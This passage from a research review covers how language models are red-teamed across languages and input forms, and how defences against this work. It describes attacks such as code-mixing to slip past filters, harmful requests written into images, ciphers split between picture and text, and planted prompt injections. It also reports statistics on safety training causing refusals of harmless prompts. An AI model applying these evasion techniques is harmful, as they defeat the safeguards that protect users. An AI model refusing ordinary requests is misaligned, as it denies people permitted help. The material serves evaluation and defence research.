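What offends people also depends on where they live. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states to find harmful outputs from image generators. Some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of an association between cats and witchcraft. Indian participants objected to pictures of people keeping peacocks as pets, which is illegal in India, and of people entering a temple in sandals.

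Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a similar exercise for text. Participants tested four language models for cultural bias in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The in-person event in November 2024 had 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), and over 300 people took part online. An organiser quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) said that race might be the most prominent stereotype in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere.

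Both exercises show that people in different places notice different failures. They are weaker evidence about the harms attackers seek, because the participants were volunteers or recruits looking for offensive or biased outputs rather than people with other aims, such as fraud.

### How people frame a request

Attackers can appeal to authority, invent an emergency, flatter the model or ask it to play a character. People from different cultures may favour different approaches, just as they may differ in how they persuade one another. There is very little evidence for this, because most multilingual tests do not let local people choose the approach.

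Kaneko and colleagues wrote their templates in English and had them translated, with instructions to preserve the meaning, tone and structure exactly. Choi and colleagues used language models to devise the disguises in their test. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) argues that automated systems lack the idioms and cultural norms needed to write realistic attacks in languages such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. If so, such tests may miss the attacks local people would find most natural.

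The role-play result from Ford and colleagues has the same limit. Their Spanish prompts were close translations from English, so they don't show how Mexican attackers would try to persuade a model if they wrote prompts from scratch.

One study did let people write attacks in their own language. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students at a university in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking prompts in each. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and claims of special privileges. Many of the techniques were known from earlier research. The study had no comparable group from another country, so we can't tell whether any of the students' habits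 were Italian or just typical of students on a robotics course.

### Scripts, mixed languages and wordplay

Scripts and language mixing are easier to measure than cultural style, but their effects may not be cultural. In TukaBench, models gave more off-target answers in Amharic, which is written in the Ge'ez script, than in Hausa, although Akinode and colleagues place the two languages in similar resource tiers. For the requests written in Nigeria, 31% of GPT-5.2's answers in Amharic were off-target, compared with 8% in Hausa. The researchers suggest that this is because models split Ge'ez text into too many tokens. Such a technical weakness could affect anyone using the script, whatever their culture.

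Mixed-language prompts made older models easier to jailbreak, but TukaBench found no such general effect. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language requests, GPT-4o's off-target answers fell from about 21% to 13%, probably because it understood the requests better. Its unsafe answers also fell, from about 26% to 24%. On average, unsafe answers fell by 1 to 8 percentage points in each of the six models compared, though they rose for some languages.

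Rastogi and colleagues took prompts that mixed English with other languages, translated the non-English parts into English, and ran both versions through two prompt filters. Google's ShieldGemma missed the mixed versions of 39% of the prompts it flagged in full English. Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language, missed about 25%. The researchers conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past filters.

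The filters also flagged some mixed prompts that they passed in English. Overall, Perspective API flagged 20.6% of mixed prompts and 20.9% of English ones, while ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% and 5.5%. Mixing languages therefore made the filters inconsistent but hardly more lenient on average. Single words sometimes decided the outcome. One prompt passed with a local word for "mosque" but was flagged with the English one, and another was flagged with a local word for "rope" but passed in English. An attacker could still exploit this inconsistency by trying several versions of a prompt.

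Wordplay has been studied the least. Puns and similar-sounding words can hide a subject from outsiders, and translating a test set usually loses them. The nearest evidence comes from the cultural-awareness part of XL-SafetyBench, where models did worst on symbolic taboos, which include unlucky numbers and superstitions based on words that sound alike. Models noticed 31.5% of these problems, compared with 56.3% of legal ones. A model that misses a pun in a harmless conversation might also miss one in an attack, but Choi and colleagues did not test that.

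### Where the attack comes from

An attacker's location is easy to confuse with their culture and easy to fake. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) tested the effect of location alone by sending identical English jailbreaks through internet connections in five cities. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each city.

| Model | Tokyo | Mumbai | San Francisco | Moscow | Berlin |
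|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.1% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.1% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4% | 10.1% | 8.8% | no result | no result |

For the three models tested in all five cities, the differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.18 or higher). But the test could easily have missed a real effect, because it had a good chance of detecting one only if a single city differed from the others by about 5 to 8 points. Moscow had the highest rate in all three models. If location makes no difference, the chance of the same city ranking highest for all three is 1 in 25, but Pal noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it does little more than justify another test.

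A bigger problem is that those three models may never have received the location. Pal reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever company is running the model, and that company may not learn which city a request came from. Of the models in the table, Pal contacted only Gemini directly. Three cities are also too few to conclude much.

Location can affect other kinds of moderation. Pal cites Lipphardt and colleagues' study of about 700,000 replies from 15 models reached from 12 locations, in which moderation of sensitive topics differed by up to 60%. However, the language changed along with the location, and the study did not test jailbreaks. Even a clear effect of location would probably come from a company's rules for different countries, since the model receives the same words wherever the user is.

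Researchers tried to connect national culture with computer attacks before today's language models existed. Char Sample, a computer security researcher, looked for links between attacks on computer networks and the national-culture scores developed by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Hofstede rated countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, originally using surveys of IBM employees. In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected that one company's employees could not represent a nation.

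Such scores are also hard to apply to attackers. A national average gives little information about any individual, and people who attack computers are unlikely to be typical of their country. Investigators may get the country wrong, because attackers can route their traffic through another one. Even if attacks from two countries differ, the cause could be laws, wages, available targets or the chance of arrest rather than culture.

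### Evidence from real misuse

Several of these tests use harms from real events. Akinode and colleagues based the requests written in Nigeria on documented problems such as religious scams and election disinformation. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) built its test prompts from published fact-checks, because false claims vary by culture as well as by language. These sources show that people commit the harms, but not how often anyone asks an AI model for help with them or how they phrase the requests.

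Developers' records of actual conversations would be better evidence. AI companies' public reports on misuse can confirm that particular operations took place, but they cover only what a company caught and chose to disclose. They also tend to identify operators by country or as state-backed groups. A state-backed group's budget, mission and orders may explain its targets and methods without reference to culture. To learn how culture affects misuse, researchers would need to compare people pursuing similar aims with similar resources, including those whose attempts failed or went unnoticed.

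### Attacks written independently in different places

In a direct experiment, researchers would recruit people from different cultures with similar experience, give them the same goals, models, training and pay, and let them write attacks in whatever way came naturally. The researchers could then compare how the attacks were framed and how often they succeeded. No study covered here comes close to meeting all these conditions while testing requests for dangerous help.

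The closest study is the one on image generators by Rastogi and colleagues. Students in four places wrote their own prompts through the same interface and submitted 26,139 prompt-and-image pairs that they considered harmful. Submissions from Nigeria more often involved hate, harassment and ethnicity, while those from the two Indian states more often involved religion. Violence, nudity and professions came up in all four places.

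The students did not work independently enough for a fair comparison. The organisers encouraged them, including in weekly feedback, to draw on local symbols and their own experiences, so the prompts have a local character partly because of the instructions. Participants in India had weekly quotas and fixed payments, whereas those in Ghana and Nigeria were paid per prompt. The data also contain only the attempts that students submitted as failures of the model, so they cannot show whose attacks worked more often.

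Culturally specific terms appeared in 58% of the students' prompts but in 74% of those from an earlier open contest online, even though an estimated 57% of the contest's participants were from North America. A single person contributed a large part of the contest's data, which may explain the difference. The students' references covered a wider range of subjects, including food, rituals and law, while the contest's were more often about art. The four groups of students chose similar mixes of subjects.

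Better comparisons are rare partly because of staffing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who test language models by attacking them, none of whom had done this work with experts from outside computer science. Anthropologists, linguists and criminologists would be well suited to help study how people in different societies try to misuse AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) lists how to adapt such testing to other languages and cultures as an open question.

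## How can one tell whether a model is safe in a given language or form of input?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of safety, but a model can score well on it by misunderstanding its input. Suppose a tester sends two models the same 100 harmful prompts in one language and sorts the answers by hand. A model engages with a prompt if it complies or refuses.

| Model | Complied | Refused | Irrelevant answer | ASR | Complied, among prompts engaged with |
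|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 70 | 10% | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| B | 15 | 83 | 2 | 15% | 15 of 98 (15%) |

Model A has the lower ASR and for now gives dangerous help less often. But when it engages with a prompt, it complies about twice as often as model B, so its low ASR probably reflects safety-by-failure.

The 33% does not predict what A's ASR would be if it understood the language better. The 30 prompts it engaged with may be the simplest ones, and it might refuse the other 70 more or less often. If A understood everything and treated those 30 prompts as before, its ASR could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The same calculation for B gives 15% to 17%, so the test measures B's behaviour fairly well but barely measures A's. The 33% also comes from a small sample, since 10 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

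*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, an open model, on 315 harmful requests in Swahili and had two AI judges label the answers. GPT-4o labelled 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 133 as unsafe and 71 as invalid. The two attack success rates are nearly the same (41% and 42%). Excluding invalid answers raises them to 59% by GPT-4o's labels and 55% by Claude's, so the corrected figure depends more on the judge. In English, neither judge found any invalid answers.

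Misunderstanding explains much less in leading commercial models. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations, each a model run at particular settings. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, and 16 of those were Grok models. Only 2.2% of the Grok models' answers showed incomprehension, and after correcting for it, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than every low-resource language. English therefore does seem to be less safe in these models, but the count of 22 makes the pattern look more widespread than it is because it includes a few models tested at several settings.

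A tester can also measure the model's comprehension directly by sending it harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language and form. For pictures and recordings, the tester can ask the model to transcribe the words.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately.

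One published comparison of jailbreaks fails the first condition because it gave one method 392 attempts per request and counted a single success as enough, but judged the rival method on one answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

A comparison between languages can mislead even when testers make the same number of attempts in each. Suppose a model always complies with 10% of English prompts and never with the rest, but complies with every Swahili prompt 10% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, the ASR is 10% in both languages. With ten attempts, counting any success, it stays at 10% in English but rises to 65% in Swahili. Real differences are smaller, but Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages. The one-attempt and ten-attempt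 figures are both useful, because the first describes a single request and the second a persistent attacker, but testers should not compare one with the other.

The prompts must also be harmful, because refusing harmless ones raises a model's safety score without protecting anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak test and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. MultiJail, the multilingual set that Deng and colleagues built from 315 English requests, has a milder version of this problem. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

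Sample size limits how precisely a tester can compare languages. If a model gives five unsafe answers to 100 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate, a tester needs roughly 430 prompts in each language, or fewer if both languages use matching prompts.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Translating one English set of prompts in principle gives every language the same requests, but translation errors can change them. Native speakers translated MultiJail's prompts. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of those checked. One translation had changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car".

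To find out how much such errors matter, the researchers borrowed a method from exam design, where a question may be unfairly hard for one group of pupils. They modelled the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor a measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

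Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. But the 50 most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. Bad translations therefore seem to distort results for particular prompts more than averages.

Even a perfect translation may not suit the culture of the people who speak the language. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI. They did not check ordinary prompts this way, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Laws also differ between countries. In the ten-language test by Vij and colleagues, Canadian officials judged the Cantonese answers. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with it would not have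 broken the law there.

Cultural adaptation tries to remove such mismatches. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a controlled comparison by replacing the harmful words in English prompts with blanks. A language model translated these templates and filled the blanks with either generic harmful terms or local names, events and organisations. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms produced matching harmless prompts. The table gives results for 200 original requests in 60 languages.

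| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | ASR, with local terms | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
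| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo was the least safe model on translated prompts, but an English test would have ranked it among the safest and Llama as the least safe. The average attack success rate was lower with local terms than with translation in seven of the eight models, and again in seven of eight on a second set of 500 requests. Neuwinger and colleagues stress that local terms expose failures that translation misses, which may still be true of individual prompts.

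Akinode and colleagues found the opposite for African settings, but adapting their requests also made them more detailed, whereas these templates change little besides the harmful term. This difference strengthens the suspicion that the wording, and not only the cultural setting, raised the African figures. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two studies also used different models and languages.

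Native prompts, which speakers of a language write from scratch, can cover harms that have no English equivalent and are more likely to sound natural. But they have no exact counterpart in other languages, so a higher attack success rate in one language may come from the topics its writers chose. A tester therefore needs matched prompts to compare languages and native prompts to find local failures, and should report the two sets of results separately.

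### What back-translation misses

Testers often check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This catches obvious errors. For example, if "hot-wire a car" were mistranslated as "warm a car", it would probably come back as "warm a car" and look wrong next to the original.

Translating a prompt back into English is a poor check on whether the translation sounds natural. A clumsy word-for-word translation can come back as perfect English because it kept the English structure. A translation program may also turn a garbled sentence into a plausible English one. Conversely, a good idiomatic translation may come back in different words and look like a mistake. Tone is also easily lost. In 5 of the 12 mismatches that native speakers found, the translation was accurate but the prompt came across differently, for example as less threatening or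 more formal.

Some researchers compare translations directly with the originals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two AI judges to check whether translated requests kept the same action, target and constraints. Between 86.5% and 100% passed, depending on the judge and the set of requests, but AI judges may misread languages they handle poorly. The paper also repeated part of the experiment with another translator, which helps to show whether the results depend on the choice of translator.

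The same problem arises when testers translate answers into English before labelling them. A fluent translation can make a confused answer look like competent help, or lose the detail that made an answer dangerous.

### How judge errors create false gaps

Most large tests use a language model to label answers. Let A be the true ASR, T the share of unsafe answers that the judge correctly flags, and F the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

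measured ASR = T × A + F × (1 − A)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured ASRs are still 46% and 60%, because the judge flags 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make each type of error at the same rate on both systems, not just to be equally accurate.

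The same arithmetic applies to one model in two languages. When the true ASR is low, false alarms matter most. If it is 2% in both languages and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers, wrongly flagging 1% of safe answers in English and 6% in Swahili gives measured rates of 2.8% and 7.7%. Human labels for a random sample in each language let a tester estimate T and F and recover the true rate:

A = (measured ASR − F) / (T − F)

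Simple agreement between judge and humans can mislead. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with humans 95% of the time and detects nothing. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Disentangling Language Effects*, GPT-4o gave the same score as a native speaker for 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese ones and 78% of Hindi ones. A version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was 0.72 for English, 0.75 for Chinese and 0.73 for Hindi, so GPT-4o was not clearly a worse judge in Hindi. Each language had only one human annotator.

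Other results vary widely. Vij and colleagues found disagreement in more than 5% of cases in six of ten languages. Besides Japanese and Telugu, the highest rates were in Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%) and French (8.3%), so the errors do not simply depend on how much text is available in a language. Shi and colleagues report 93% average agreement for GPT-5 across their ten languages. Zhang and colleagues report 93% to 97% agreement and a kappa of at least 0.80, but they used only 30 answers per language, and their human raters relied on Google Translate in six of the ten languages. For 12 languages of South Asia, *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 with GPT-4o as judge.

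A judge can agree closely with humans and still be misleading if its definition of safety is poor. The judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) agreed with humans about 94% of the time, but it was instructed to count incoherent answers as safe. Similar totals are also weak evidence that a judge and humans agree on individual answers. In a separate check in the study with the Swahili answers from Llama, humans labelled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 of the same 300 unsafe. They disagreed on at least 14 answers and possibly many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

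Researchers often check judges where checking is easiest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on many kinds of language task. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, and in 8 they made no direct check. One team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. A better check is to have several native speakers of each language label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

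### Harmless requests and the worst language

A model that refuses every message in Amharic has an ASR of zero in that language but is useless there. Testers therefore need to report false positives (refusals of harmless prompts) for each language alongside the ASR. GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave unsafe answers to the prompts in the table above, but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The newer Apertus model gave far fewer unsafe answers than the older one of the same size, but refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. These refusal figures may be too high, because human experts accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

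Safety training can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies from which researchers had removed the refusal mechanism. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer to harmless questions that sound sensitive, and the loss of helpfulness from safety training was measured by how often the judge preferred the altered copy. In most models, this loss was greater in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English.

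On two of the three question sets, differences in refusals explained little of that gap. The safety-trained models answered, but their answers were less complete or less usable, so counting refusals would have missed the loss. In Qwen3, the loss was small in some languages only because safety training had little effect there. The questions were machine-translated, so translation errors may account for some of the differences.

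An average over languages can hide a serious failure in one of them, as Vicuna's average hid its failure in Bengali. It can also rank models in the wrong order, because a model's score in its worst language matters more when an attacker can choose the language. In figures that Yong and colleagues reproduce for two older models, ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

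Because each measurement is noisy, the highest attack success rate (ASR) measured across many languages tends to overstate the true rate. If a model's true ASR is 5% in each of ten languages and a tester uses 100 prompts per language, the highest measured rate will typically be 8% or 9%. The tester should retest the language with the highest rate, using new prompts, before concluding that it is a weak spot.

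### Who tests what

The widest official tests come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024, and finds none published after July 2025. The network has since issued guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

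The second exercise, by Vij and colleagues, tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. An answer had to be both safe and relevant to count as acceptable, so gibberish did not improve a model's score. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally scored slightly lower in other languages than in English, though both protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. Most results come from a single run, and all the prompts were text.

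The third exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and adding Hindi. Some tasks involved fraud or leaks of private data, and others had malicious instructions planted in files or web pages, which makes the exercise one of the few multilingual tests of prompt injection.

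Average pass rates were about 46% and 23%, but these figures partly measure competence, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. English was slightly ahead overall, but there was no consistent pattern across languages. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict.

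*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that participants in Singapore's multicultural red-teaming challenge, which tested for bias rather than dangerous help, got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The brief also describes AILuminate, a test by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese and includes prompts combining text and images. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. AILuminate comes closest to testing each form of input in each language, but the brief gives no results and does not specify whether the same image prompts are used in every language.

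A 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues found that developers' own reports seldom covered multilingual safety. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledged that tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still concentrate on English. It recommends testing pictures and sound in each target language, validating judges separately for each language, and avoiding a single overall score. It also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, since a failure may lie in the model or in the filters around it.

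Researchers outside these bodies have shown that it is feasible to test combinations of language and form of input. Shi and colleagues did so with pictures in ten languages, and Derner and Batistič with typed and image versions of the same requests in seven. A full test of ten languages in four forms would have 40 combinations. At 430 prompts each, a tester would have to collect and label 17,200 answers per model. Automated judges make that practical, but finding native speakers to check the judges' labels in every language is harder.

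## How do defences for image, audio and text inputs work?

Defences that act before, inside, beside or after the model have different information to work with, which largely determines the attacks they miss.

A guard model that accepts only text cannot read a harmful request written in a picture. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests through three guard models, first as typed text and then as plain writing in a picture accompanied by a harmless typed sentence. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which accept only text, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests. Neither blocked any of the requests in pictures, because they received only the harmless sentence. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts text and pictures, blocked 99 requests in each form.

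This failure barely showed in the attack success rate (ASR), because the model behind the guards, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused most of the requests on its own. Only 4% of the pictures succeeded even with the text-only guards. With Pixtral-12B, a less cautious model, the ASR for pictures was 60% with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. The ASR of a defended system depends on both the defence and the model, so a useless defence can still have a low ASR if the model is cautious.

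### Converting pictures and speech to text

If a model's safeguards work best on text, one remedy is to convert other inputs to text first. How much this helps depends on the model. *MSTS* (2025) compared 400 harmful prompts that combined text and an image with text-only versions of the same prompts. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the combined prompts and 2.5% of the text-only versions. It also misunderstood fewer of the text-only versions, so the improvement isn't explained by a failure to understand the prompts. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to about 1% of both, so conversion could hardly make it safer on these prompts.

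In ECSO, a method from 2024, the model answers the request normally and then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmful, it describes the picture in words and answers again from the description, without the picture. This takes several calls to the model, and it gives no protection if the model fails to recognise its first answer as harmful.

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) instead checks the input before the model answers, by analysing the picture in several ways. One program marks the areas that most and least influence an image-recognition model, a second cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any written words. GPT-4o describes the first two results in text. These descriptions, the extracted words and the user's typed prompt go into a template with instructions for the protected model to consider them together and either give a set refusal or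 answer safely. Something one analysis misses may show up in another, and the model can compare the picture with the typed prompt once both are text.

On MM-SafetyBench, DefenSee cut the ASR of MiniGPT-4, an older open model, from 46–49% to 0.9–1.7%, depending on the type of picture. On a LLaVA model, it cut the ASR from about 40% to 0.1%. The average response took 6.7 seconds instead of 5.2. The protected models refused 12% and 14% of 218 harmless questions, a high rate for an everyday assistant.

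The low success rates probably overstate how well DefenSee works. They average two measures, one of which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. DefenSee tells the model to use such a phrase, whereas ECSO aims for a harmless answer, which may not contain one. This could be why ECSO appears almost useless in the same comparison, with an ASR of 43% on MiniGPT-4 against 47% for no defence. A defence can also score well partly by refusing ordinary advice, because about a third of the test requests (555 of 1,680) concern legal, financial or health advice or government decisions.

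It is also unclear how much the multiple readings matter. On one set of pictures, removing any one of the three readings raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.3%. GPT-4o's descriptions may have provided much of the protection, since GPT-4o is far more capable than either of the protected models.

To limit false refusals, DefenSee skips its checks for inputs that closely resemble a stored harmless example but no stored harmful one. An attacker who knew this could try to imitate the harmless examples. Wang, Fok and Thing did not test DefenSee against such an attacker or against adversarial perturbations.

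Converting images or audio to text always discards information. A description omits whatever the describing model treats as unimportant. A transcript omits hostile tone, urgency and background sound, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. Removing tone can help a defender, because panicked or angry delivery got requests past Qwen2-Audio in Qian and Li's tests. But "I know where you'll be tonight" can be a threat or a friendly remark depending on the tone, and the transcript is the same for both. A defence that checks video frame by frame loses the order of events, so it may miss a film that shows how to assemble a dangerous device if no single frame is alarming.

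### Comparing versions of the input

Some defences rely on attacks being more fragile than ordinary requests. JailGuard makes 19 altered versions of an input and flags the input if the model's answers differ too much. CIDER removes noise from a picture in steps and measures how much the picture's similarity to the typed text changes. A perturbation computed for one exact set of pixels may stop working after such changes, which makes the attack detectable.

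Defences can also make models less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested the defence CIDER on questions about photographs taken by blind people. Many of the photographs were blurred or badly framed. CIDER reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 56.2% to 35.2% and added 8.5 seconds per input. These drawbacks most affected people who depend on the system because they cannot see the pictures themselves.

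### Added safety instructions

AdaShield, from 2024, adds text to the user's prompt that tells the model to look for harm before answering. One version uses fixed wording and another adapts the wording to the request. Neither needs retraining or adds noticeable delay, so later defences are often compared with AdaShield.

In tests by Wang, Fok and Thing, the fixed instruction cut the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 from about 47% to 10%. It also led MiniGPT-4 to refuse 19% of harmless questions and LLaVA to refuse 30%. The instruction makes a model more likely to refuse without making it better at recognising harm, so the defence tends to fail when the attacker disguises the request well.

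### Monitoring how text and picture combine

FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues introduced in July 2026, checks the model's internal calculations for signs that the text and picture are interacting abnormally. It draws on partial information decomposition, a mathematical framework for dividing up the information that two sources give about something. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two combined. For example, if two coins are tossed, neither result alone shows whether they match, but both together do.

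FlowGuard runs the model three times: on the text alone, on the picture with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and on both together. Each time it records the probabilities of every possible first token of the answer. Call these three sets of probabilities Pₜ, Pᵥ and Pₘ. FlowGuard then computes four numbers:

Uᵥ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pₜ)

Uₜ = D(Pₘ ‖ Pᵥ)

R = 1 − JSD(Pₜ, Pᵥ)

S = [H(Pₜ) + H(Pᵥ)] / 2 − H(Pₘ)

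D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows when tokens that are likely in the first are unlikely in the second. Uᵥ therefore measures how much the picture changed the prediction made from the text, and Uₜ measures how much the text changed the prediction made from the picture. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones, so R measures how closely the separate predictions agree. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. S is positive when combining text and picture makes the model more certain and negative when it makes the model less certain.

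Suppose there were only two possible first words, and the model gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% whether it saw only the text or only the picture. The two predictions are identical, so R is 1, and each has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the combined input gives 50% and 50%, its entropy is 1 bit and S is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53. Neither part looks odd alone, but the model is less certain when it sees both. In one of the experiments, S averaged +0.42 for harmless inputs and −0.31 for attacks.

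These four numbers are rough stand-ins for the quantities in the original framework, which would be impractical to compute for a large model. FlowGuard decides what counts as abnormal using an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits data at random and flags points that are quickly separated from the rest. Yeon and colleagues trained it only on 10,000 harmless picture-and-question pairs, so it does not depend on a list of known attacks.

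The table gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 for requests from MM-SafetyBench. The last row gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of harmless questions.

| Attack | No defence | CIDER | UniGuard | ECSO | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 38.2% | 32.6% | 14.8% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Long series of false examples in text | 58.4% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 57.1% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
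| Request written in an image | 84.0% | 15.6% | 68.1% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Picture and text computed together | 96.0% | 21.8% | 82.4% | 12.4% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Cipher divided between picture and text | 94.8% | 23.9% | 80.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy lost on harmless questions | – | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Only a simple version of UniGuard is included here, which adds one fixed sentence to the prompt. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that accepts text and images, was better than FlowGuard at stopping text attacks and requests written in images. FlowGuard did best when the attack depended on both the text and the image. In the cipher attack, the typed words look innocent and the image supplies the colours needed to recover the harmful ones, so a filter for forbidden words and a filter for violent images would both miss it, however accurate they were.

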